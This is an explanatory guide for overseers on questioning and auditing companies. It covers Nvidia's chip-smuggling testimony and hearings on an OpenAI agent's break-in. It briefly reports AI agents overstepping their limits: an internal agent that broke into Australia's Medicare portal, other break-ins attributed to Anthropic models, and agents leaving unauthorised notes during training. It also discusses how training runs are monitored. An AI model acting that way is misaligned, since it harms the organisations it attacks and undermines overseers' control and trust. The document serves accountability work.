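Even a judge with 67% accuracy will mostly suspect true answers when few answers are false. Suppose a witness gives 100 answers, of which 10 are false. A judge who is right 67% of the time, on true and false answers alike, will suspect about 36 answers, and only 18% of those will be false. The table shows the same calculation for other judges, including one as accurate as the trained Swedish interviewers in Hartwig's experiment.

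| Judge | False answers she suspects (of 10) | True answers she suspects (of 90) | Share of her suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (recognises 47% of lies and 61% of truths) | 4.7 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Right 67% of the time | 6.7 | 29.7 | 18% |
| Right 85% of the time | 8.5 | 13.5 | 39% |
| Right 90% of the time | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The true answers outnumber the false ones nine to one, so most of the answers the judge suspects are true. If half the answers were false, the judge with 67% accuracy would be correct in 67% of her suspicions. Nobody knows what share of executives' answers are false.

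Suspicion can still help staff decide what to check first. If they checked the 36 answers this judge suspects, they could expect to find about seven false ones, compared with fewer than four among 36 chosen at random. But about three false answers would remain among those she believed. She would also miss many misleading truths, because these experiments mostly asked people to tell true statements from false ones.

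### What executives say to investors

Researchers have also looked for signs of deception in executives' words. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina studied nearly 30,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results and answer financial analysts' questions. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to the accounts discussed on the call, then used the executives' choice of words to predict which ones were deceptive.

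Predictions of deception based on executives' words were 6% to 16% better than a random guess. Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words that express anxiety. They also appealed more often to general knowledge, with phrases like "you know". These patterns may help a regulator choose which of a thousand companies to examine, but they are very weak evidence against one person. Some honest executives also use extremely positive words, and a chief executive may not have known that the accounts were wrong.

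*Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (2021), by Ian Gow and the same two researchers, found that about 11% of analysts' questions got a non-answer, which could be a refusal, a claim to be unable to answer or an offer to reply after the call. The rate was similar across industries and stable over time. Companies were less willing to disclose information when they faced more competition, and more willing before they raised money. An executive may therefore avoid a question for ordinary commercial reasons, but a committee may still be entitled to the answer.

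### Jensen Huang's twelve hours

In December 2026, congressional committees spent three days questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, about how the company's AI chips had reached China despite US export controls. Many questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang says Nvidia complied with export law and never knowingly diverted chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter said investigators do not view the company as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

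On 1 December, the leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath in a closed room for nearly 12 hours. After three chairmen threatened a subpoena, he had agreed to come voluntarily, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). The people in the room were the two chairmen, the senior Democrats, a lawyer from each committee, and Huang's staff and lawyers, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

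The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists facts about Megaspeed that Huang said he did not know or recall. They include how many AI chips Nvidia had sold the company, how much revenue the sales brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on it, and why the sales had stopped. The committee says he had 27 days to prepare. He repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance and checks on customers.

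The committees asked Huang many times whether he stood by his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that he said of smuggling, "I've seen reports," and that he understood Nvidia's legal and finance team investigated them. He never answered yes or no, but the committees established that he would not repeat the denial under oath.

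One of Huang's answers changed when the question became narrower. The committees were also investigating his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation, and Huang said he had never suspected it. According to WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, the committees asked whether the former executive had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, and he said, "I do not believe so." They later asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in a room with her and the devices, and he said he believed he had, in Shanghai in 2024. The committees had first asked Huang for a conclusion, then for a fact they could use to draw their own. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang also said he had no reason to believe that anyone had done anything to the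 devices.

### His general counsel, the next day

The committees put many of the same questions to Teter on 2 December, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* (2026). He answered under oath for nine and a half hours. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Teter "knew all the answers", according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, who had also sat through the interview, complained that Teter had failed to give clear answers on export compliance.

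Teter did provide new facts. According to the committee's summary, he said the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling an advanced chip, the H200, to China. He said Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, and that he presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies. The committees can check his account with the agencies and look for the edited drafts.

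Mast said that Teter's answers "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Some of the differences that lawmakers described are more serious than others.

The clearest contradiction is Teter's denial that he was in charge of export compliance. Meeks said Teter described a group of about 52 people, and Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge. Both witnesses may have been sincere, because people in a large company can disagree about who is responsible. But Huang later said Teter had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no-sell" list, which suggests Teter had at least some authority. Job descriptions and the record of that decision would be better evidence than a third interview.

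Moolenaar also contrasted the two men's habits on trips to China, where Huang carried his own phone and laptop and Teter used loaned devices. The difference may reflect how seriously each took the risk of spying, but both statements can be true.

Lawmakers learned from Teter that the former Megaspeed executive had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia. Meeks found it "incredible" that Huang had not mentioned this. Whether Huang was evasive depends on what lawmakers had asked him the day before. If nobody had asked about such contacts, he had only failed to volunteer the information. Huang publicly confirmed the request the next day and said that Nvidia had not hired the executive.

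Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to contact the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to the former executive. He replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). This speculation is weak evidence about Huang's intentions. Teter's belief that Huang had withheld information from him is more useful, because staff can ask what the information was and when Teter should have received it.

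Nvidia's public reply did not address any of these points. In the statement Paoletto quotes, the company said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and reflected its commitment to working with the government. Nvidia declined to comment on the job request.

Teter's answers were detailed enough for someone to check. That is a better reason to prefer them to his boss's than his greater candor, which lawmakers praised.

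The committees questioned Huang before Teter, who knew the answers, so they could not use Teter's account to test Huang's during his interview. But this order also made Huang commit to his account before he knew what Teter would say. If the committees had kept the right to recall Huang, they could have questioned him first and still tested his account against Teter's later.

### The Senate hearing

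Huang testified for about three hours before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He was much more definite in public about smuggling than he had been in private. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia could not control what its customers' customers did with the chips.

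On Tuesday, Jensen Huang told the House committees that he didn't know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. On Thursday, he told senators that Teter had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list in June 2025, after someone blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang said he had learned the details only that week. His "I don't know" may well have been true on Tuesday, but the answer was easy to find, and a written demand could have produced it within a couple of days without a Senate hearing.

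Huang still could not recall when he had learned that Megaspeed was on the list, and this date matters more than most of the other things he couldn't remember. In November 2025, five months after the listing, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. If he knew by then that his general counsel had cut off a customer for blocking inspections, he left out something important. If he learned later, he may have been repeating in good faith what his staff had told him.

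He also told senators that he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, so he knew of official suspicions when he gave the interview, although an investigation is not proof. Senator Elizabeth Warren read his November words back to him and asked whether Nvidia's chips had been going to China at the time. He answered that Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that answer covered only one customer. When she pressed him, he said, "I made statements that were truthful." She accused him of lying to the public and investors, and he denied it. A better follow-up would have been "Which investigations had Nvidia finished by that day, and who told you the results?"

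### Deleted messages and White House advice

Emails and messages are the obvious way to find out when someone learned something, but Huang told the House committees that he routinely deleted his messages, and promised to keep them from now on. Reports differ on what he said about his messages with President Trump. Meeks told reporters that Huang had said an automatic setting deleted some of them, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Admits Deleting Messages With Donald Trump*. According to WKNO's account of the transcript, Huang said he couldn't recall whether he had deleted any. He may have said both at different points, but an overseer should check a lawmaker's summary against the transcript before quoting it.

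A setting that deletes messages automatically doesn't show that anyone meant to hide something. It matters more when Huang or his staff turned the setting on, and whether it stayed on after he learned of the government's investigation. Other people in the conversations may still have their copies, so the overseers' staff should ask for a list of those people while the witness is in the room.

Requests to preserve records can come too late or cover too little. Senator Cory Booker wrote to Nvidia's board on 25 November 2026 and asked it to keep records going back to 1 January 2026, which leaves out both the June 2025 listing and the Bloomberg interview. The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said at the hearing that he would make a broader demand, for Nvidia to preserve everything related to the matter, however tangential (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony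 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Meeks also said Huang had testified that the White House gave him guidance before the interview, including a reminder to be "thoughtful". The committee received a copy of a White House memo. Witnesses normally prepare with their own lawyers. Huang's testimony touched on the administration's export decisions, so the White House had an interest in his answers, although "thoughtful" could just mean "careful". Huang said he had spoken to Trump after the committees asked him to appear, but that they had not discussed his testimony.

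Any overseer can begin by asking the witness whom he has talked to about the interview, apart from his own lawyers, and whether anyone gave him anything in writing about it. The answers help her judge whether two witnesses agree because they remember the same events or because they read the same memo.

### What a count of phrases leaves out

The two chairmen released the transcript on 4 December, and it runs to 253 pages, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees*. The committees counted 138 times that Huang said "I do not recall" and 122 times that he said "I don't know", a total of 260, or about one every three minutes (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The chairmen accused him of "willful blindness".

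The count of 260 can't show whether he was evasive, because it depends partly on how many questions the committees asked. If they asked ten on each page of the transcript, 260 would be about one in ten, close to the usual rate of non-answers on earnings calls. If they asked five, it would be about one in five. Questioners can also raise the count by asking about the same thing repeatedly, or by asking for details that no chief executive would know.

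An honest witness may often use phrases like "I do not recall". Lawyers tell their clients not to guess under oath, because a wrong guess can look like a lie. Huang's lawyers had good reason to give him that advice, since a criminal investigation of Megaspeed was under way. An evasive witness will use the same phrases, because it is hard to prove what someone remembers. A false "I do not recall" can be perjury, but a prosecutor would need strong evidence, such as an email from the week of the testimony in which the witness discussed what he claims to have forgotten.

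The two phrases also mean different things. "I don't know" describes what the witness knows today, while "I do not recall" leaves open that he once knew. The count also gives every answer the same weight. It matters a great deal when Huang heard about the no-sell list, but hardly at all whether he can remember how many chips Megaspeed bought, because Nvidia has the invoices.

Comparing Huang's answers with Teter's would be more informative than the total. If Teter answered a question from memory, the information was available at the top of the company. That doesn't establish that it reached Huang, but staff would know where to look next. During the interview, a questioner also asked Huang whether he had a memory disorder, which gave staff no lead to follow.

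### What to ask after "I do not recall"

Suppose the chief executive of Calder AI, the invented company, says he doesn't recall when he first heard about the March break-in. The committee's lawyer should first find out what he means. She can ask, "Are you saying that nobody told you before 9 April, or that you can't say either way?" If he says nobody told him, she can check the alert log for evidence that somebody did. If he says he can't say either way, she has established that he doesn't deny being told, and he will find it harder to deny it later.

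She then asks who would know. He may name the head of security, and staff should interview that person before the two can compare accounts. Next she asks what record would show it, such as an alert log, a calendar or meeting minutes. He may not know this either, but someone at Calder will.

The lawyer also asks whether anyone told him, and how such news normally reaches him. These questions cover emails, meetings and remarks in a corridor, which "Did you receive a report?" would miss. If he says nobody told him, she can ask whether he ever asked his staff not to bring him such news. US courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This is what the chairmen's phrase "willful blindness" means. Proving it takes evidence of what someone did to avoid finding out, and a poor memory under questioning isn't enough.

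Finally, she asks for a written answer by a set date. It should name the person who looked for the information and list the records they searched. Otherwise the company can write "We have been unable to confirm the date" after searching one inbox. Lawyers will draft the reply carefully, but unlike a witness's memory, it commits the company.

The table applies this to some of the gaps in Huang's testimony. The people and records are likely places to look.

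| What Huang did not know or recall | Who would probably know | What record would probably show it |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, and for how much | The finance department | Invoices and shipping records |
| What checks Nvidia made on Megaspeed | The compliance staff | The customer's file |
| Why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed | Teter | The entry on the no-sell list and the messages around it |
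| When Huang learned of that decision | Whoever told him | Emails, calendars and other people's copies of his messages |

Asking all these questions about 260 answers, at two minutes per answer, would have taken nearly nine hours of a 12-hour interview. Staff should ask the full set only about answers that affect their conclusions, and put the rest on a single list for the company to answer in writing. A senator with five minutes probably has time only for "Who would know, and will you send us the answer by 18 December?"

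Sometimes the company will reply that it doesn't know either. If Calder has no record of when its chief executive heard about a break-in, the committee can't prove that he misled anyone. But the committee has learned that a serious alert can reach the top of the company without being recorded, and it can ask Calder to start recording such alerts and to say who will be responsible for doing so.

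## Running a public hearing: what AI hearings have yielded

Committees do much of their questioning of AI companies in public, where members have little time and each wants to be heard. They can learn more in the same time if members agree beforehand who will ask about each topic and who will follow up.

### A running order

The table shows a three-hour hearing on the March break-in at Calder AI, the invented company. Besides the chair, seven members take part.

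| Time | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before | Calder sends its opening statement in writing. | Nobody spends hearing time on it. |
| 0:00–0:10 | The chair swears in the chief executive and defines terms such as "model" and the period under discussion. | Members can keep their questions short. |
| 0:10–0:30 | The chair asks him to describe what happened, and nobody interrupts. | Members get an account to compare with his later answers. |
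| 0:30–2:15 | Each member takes one topic for 15 minutes. | A member has time to ask again. |
| 2:15–2:40 | Members return to the questions that staff have marked as unanswered. | He gains little by talking until the time runs out. |
| 2:40–2:50 | The chief executive corrects or adds to his answers. | He can explain documents that members showed him. |
| 2:50–3:00 | The chair reads out everything he has promised to do or send, with dates. | He can't easily dispute it later. |
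| Within two days | The committee sends written questions. | Staff at Calder can look up what he didn't know. |
| Within a month | The committee publishes a list of what he did and didn't answer. | The public and other overseers can see what is missing. |

The seven topics might be how the agent got out, when Calder noticed, who knew, why testing continued, whether there were other incidents, how Calder announced this one, and what the company has changed since. If the chief executive leaves a question unanswered, the next member repeats it in the same words before starting her own topic. Repeating it takes about a minute of her time.

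Members may not want to give up that minute, especially for a political opponent. US committees usually alternate questioners by party, so the follow-up would often fall to someone from the other side. The chair can instead repeat the question herself. Members also lose the freedom to ask about that morning's news, and some will mind that more.

British committees already number every question in their transcripts, which makes the final list easier to produce. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a July session on AI and the workforce, covers questions 195 to 237. Anyone can then write that a minister didn't answer question 210, and readers can check. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asks witnesses to send corrections within 14 days of receiving the transcript. A committee should publish any change of substance beside the original answer, because the change may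 reveal more than either version alone.

A report on a hearing can take much longer. New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez held a hearing in January 2026 on high-risk uses of AI and published a report on it in May. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives each of the six panels, such as industry and labor, its own chapter. That suits a committee that wants to compare points of view, but a list arranged by question is better for tracking which questions a company has yet to answer.

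The list should quote each question and answer in full and label the answer as complete, partial or missing. Staff or a hostile chair will sometimes mislabel an answer, and the full wording lets readers check the label for themselves.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

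OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, at an address for tips from the public. That was 84 days after 18 June, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach two weeks later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that an investigation would also look at why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

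Two parliamentary inquiries then wanted to hear from the company. A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear on 1 October, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither company sent anyone, and both said the invitation had come too late, as CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* reports. The other inquiry, by a joint committee, met in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend that one too and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

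### What Kwon told the committee

Kwon apologized, then took questions from the committee, which has 12 members from several parties. The table sorts his main answers and gives only the subject of a question where press accounts don't report the question itself.

| Type | Kwon's answer | Question or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | "In retrospect, we should have done what you're suggesting." | Why didn't OpenAI contact ministers directly as soon as it found out? |
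| Admission | He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. | A member suggested this to him. |
| Fact | Staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical people. | The same question about ministers |
| Fact | OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. | The delay |
| Fact | It had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public. | Other incidents |
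| Fact | Alarms now sound during tests if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. | Changes since June |
| Fact | A "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now goes to improving alignment, a substantial increase. | Computing power |
| Undertaking | OpenAI will notify affected parties at once, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened, and keep them updated. | Future incidents |
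| Undertaking | It will support a law that makes companies report incidents. | The government's plans |

These answers come from Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

The hearing was fairly productive. Kwon gave reasons for the delay and for the choice of contact, and he didn't dispute that both decisions were wrong. The commitment to notify people at once is easy to check, because any organisation OpenAI notifies can compare the date of the breach with the date of the message. But Kwon had flown in to apologise, so the committee can't take credit for everything he admitted. He could also easily accept the suggestion that nobody would have noticed the breach without OpenAI's email, since it made the company look helpful and the government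 look careless.

Several answers needed a follow-up. OpenAI had said the week before that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Kwon's statement that OpenAI had found no further Australian incidents means little unless we know how much of the data it had reviewed by 6 October. A member could also have asked whether the 48 hours in New South Wales began with the hack or with its discovery. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach, so a promise to act quickly after discovery addresses only part of the delay.

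The "low double-digit" figure for computing power is vague. In 2024 Kwon told US senators that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. The newer figure sounds like less than 20%, but alignment is only one part of safety, so the two statements may be compatible. Someone could have asked for the exact percentage, what it had been in June, and what OpenAI counts as alignment.

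The largest gap is who was responsible. A company can apologise for a mistake without disclosing who made it, and press accounts don't name anyone who decided to wait or report whether Altman knew in August.

Near the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI for Australian parents and workers. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. The question was reasonable for a country deciding how closely to work with these companies, but Kwon could have given the same answer at a promotional event.

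### Anthropic's testimony

Anthropic appeared before the committee the same day, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said of cases like OpenAI's, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked." According to KBC, he said the search covered "hundreds of millions of transcripts", meaning records of what Anthropic's models did.

Orr's answer is better than a bare denial because he described the search. But he limited it to unauthorised access to Australian government systems, which leaves out Australian companies, hospitals and universities. The committee could have asked about those, and about how Anthropic searched, because if another AI model read most of the transcripts, its error rate matters a lot.

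Orr also said that Anthropic would have told the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which The Straits Times took as a dig at OpenAI. Like Kwon's promise, this depends on how soon the company notices a breach, and Anthropic told House Democrats that the earliest of its three break-ins at other organisations went unnoticed for about three months.

Orr also welcomed mandatory reporting of incidents. A company risks little by supporting a law that doesn't exist yet, and companies could later disagree about the details. More useful questions would have been whether the reporting deadline should run from the incident or from its discovery, and whether the law should cover models the company has never released.

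### Who knew what, and when

On 23 November, seven weeks after the hearing, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) contains a timeline built around them. All times are Australian.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal. |
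| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists. |
| 19 September | By now, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have heard. |
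| 24 September | Albanese's disclosure is in the news. |

Kwon's testimony mostly fits this record. The documents also show that OpenAI had the incident on file at least 29 days before it sent the email. His explanation can therefore be tested, because if OpenAI spent those days gathering facts, it should be able to list what it learned. The email says that in the attack, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read some of its internal files and settings, and created a small test file on it. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The committee could ask which of these facts OpenAI didn't yet have on 12 August.

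The record also weakens Kwon's explanation for the choice of contact. If OpenAI wanted technical people, a public inbox that staff checked once a day was a poor way to reach them. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, and phoning it might have saved a day and a half.

OpenAI already had contacts in the Australian government. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that OpenAI staff wrote directly to officials, including some at the Treasury, in December 2025 to share draft press releases and a schedule for an announcement the next day. These officials didn't run Medicare, but they could have forwarded a warning. A committee member with these emails could have asked who decided to send the warning to a public inbox instead of to these officials.

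The hearing had also revealed little about the government's own delays. Nobody noticed OpenAI's email for nearly 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. Some of that time went on confirming and fixing the vulnerability, which is sensible before an announcement that hackers will read. Other messages show officials worrying that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. These delays don't excuse OpenAI, which took far longer. But a committee that questions only the company won't learn about the government's mistakes, so this one should also have called the agency's head of cybersecurity.

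The released papers come from the government, so they don't show what happened inside OpenAI between 12 August and 10 September. To find that out, the committee would need the company's own messages. It could at least have sent Kwon written questions once the papers came out, and the first should have been who recorded the incident in August and whom they told.

### Two Senate hearings with Sam Altman

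Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and the senators wanted advice on how to regulate AI. Altman suggested a new agency that would license the most powerful models, and Senator Kennedy asked him whether he would be qualified to run it.

The tone was friendly. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, said this reflected how well private events, including a dinner he held with lawmakers, had worked for Altman. She also thought executives encouraged the belief that AI was too hard for Congress to understand, because this belief left the industry in charge of accountability.

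When Senator Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Blumenthal first mentioned the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal put this to Altman, who said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". By offering a milder topic in his question, Blumenthal had made it easier for Altman to avoid answering, and he followed up only after Marcus noticed.

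The hearing did produce a few facts. For example, while discussing a public letter that called for a six-month pause, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. His statement was specific and had a date, so it could later be checked against the company's training records.

Altman had changed his position by the time he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. He now said it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models. He testified alongside executives from Microsoft and two other technology companies, at a hearing whose title began "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, and calls this a notable shift for leaders such as Altman.

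Altman may have had good reasons for changing his mind over two years. Senators could have quoted his earlier statement from the 2023 transcript and asked what he had learned since then that made licensing a bad idea. If he cited a cost to OpenAI, they could have asked for the figures.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi thought some senators were curious and others merely hostile, and that this had little to do with party. The most concrete new fact in 2025 probably came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said the company did not let its employees use the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. This had little to do with the safety of American models.

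### Ten hours in New York

The day before the Sydney hearing, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills, including one for a "kill switch" that could shut down a dangerous system, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. It lasted 10 hours and 8 minutes and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026), where the civic technology group BetaNYC publishes the full text. The speakers, including council members, averaged just under six minutes each.

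OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part only after the New York City Council threatened to subpoena them, while Meta agreed more willingly. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she would ask a judge to enforce it, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The other four companies' witnesses testified by video. Three worked on policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

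Menin asked them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

Dwyer's answer was probably honest, since nobody has a reliable figure. She also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can control them. Menin could have followed up by asking whether OpenAI had written down such a case for the model that attacked Hugging Face, who had approved it, and when the council could read it.

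The council also asked about Altman's comment, published the day before, that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. No one directly answered a question about who is legally responsible when AI causes a death or a large financial loss, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

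One question did concern a specific event, OpenAI's firing of safety researchers. Dwyer said she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that she then said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. A head of policy may really not know why colleagues were fired. The council needed someone from personnel or the legal department, or at least the name of the person who made the decision.

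The most memorable testimony came from former employees. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. This is an informed opinion, but an auditor can't check it. A council would gain more by asking former employees what they saw, such as which warnings managers ignored and when.

### Incidents and opinions

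In these hearings, members investigating a known incident asked specific questions, while members considering AI policy in general mostly asked for opinions because they had no particular event to ask about. After the Medicare breach, for example, Australian MPs had a date, a victim and an email, so they could ask why OpenAI had sent that email to that address.

In 2024 an Australian Senate committee spent eight months on a general inquiry into AI, and its final report complained about the companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. But the questions were about copyright and personal data, and companies facing lawsuits over both would have had good reason to avoid them in any kind of hearing.

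Four hearings and one older inquiry are far too few to prove a pattern, and they differ in other ways. Kwon was a senior executive who wanted to repair relations with a government, while three of the four companies that testified in New York sent policy staff. Journalists also favour apologies and arguments over dull facts, so press reports may understate what the longer hearings produced. There are also exceptions to the pattern, since Altman's statement about GPT-5 came from a general hearing, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered specific questions about chip smuggling by saying "I do not recall" 138 times.

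A committee with a general subject can still ask about particular facts. Menin could have asked whether anyone at each company had ever written down an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, who it was, and whether the company had used the estimate in deciding to release a model, instead of asking for the probability itself. For a city council, an even better question might have been about the city's own computers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and Menin could have asked whether any of them is a New York City agency. A witness who doesn't know can find out by the end of the week.

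## Checking answers inside the company: audits and embedded evaluators

When a company sends in an answer, the overseer has only the company's word for it. An audit checks what a leader has said against the company's systems, records and staff accounts. It can expose a lie, but it probably finds honest mistakes more often, because chief executives mostly repeat what other people have told them.

Suppose the chief executive of the invented company Calder AI tells a committee, "All our training runs are monitored." In a training run, computers adjust a model while it works through data or practises tasks. The claim matters because models can misbehave during training, before any customer uses them. For example, OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unauthorised notes during training runs in May 2026.

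### Seven steps for one claim

| Step | What the auditor does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | She agrees with Calder on what counts as a training run and as monitoring, and chooses a period, January to June. | Calder leaves out small experiments, or counts a log that nobody reads. |
| Access terms | She gets a written right to see records she chooses and to interview staff without their managers. | Calder picks the records for her. |
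| Sampling | She takes a list of all runs from the computing centre's billing records, picks 60 at random and looks for evidence that each was monitored. | She uses the monitoring team's own list, which omits any run the team never saw. |
| Interviews | She asks the chief executive, the head of monitoring and an engineer on the night shift what happens when an alarm sounds. | She hears only from managers, who describe the policy. |
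| Draft findings | She writes down what she tested, what she found and what she couldn't see. | She reports a general impression that nobody can check. |
| Company comment | Calder corrects facts and asks her to remove details that would help an attacker. | Calder softens the conclusions. |
| Publication | She publishes the findings and says who could edit them. | Readers can't tell what is missing. |

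The result depends mostly on the definitions. If "monitored" means only that a computer keeps a log, the claim is almost certainly true, but the committee learns very little from it. A stricter definition requires that software check what the model does and that a named person respond when the software raises an alarm.

Suppose Calder carried out 4,000 runs in those six months, most of them small. If 5% had no monitoring, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% had no monitoring, the sample would miss them all more than half the time. The auditor should therefore also pick some runs deliberately, such as the largest ones and those just before a known incident.

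Say she finds that 3 of the 60 randomly chosen runs had no monitoring. Her best estimate is that 200 of the 4,000 had none, though the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 560. She can tell the committee that the answer "all" was wrong, even though she can't give an exact figure.

She can also test the alarm itself. With permission from someone senior, and without warning the people on duty, she has a harmless program do something forbidden during a run and times their response.

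The interviews may explain what the auditor finds. The chief executive might say that Calder monitors every run. The head of monitoring might say that it monitors every run on the main computing cluster, and the engineer might say that she switched off one alarm because it kept sounding for no reason. All three may be honest. If Calder then comments that the three unmonitored runs were too small to matter, the auditor can print that comment next to her finding, along with the size of the runs.

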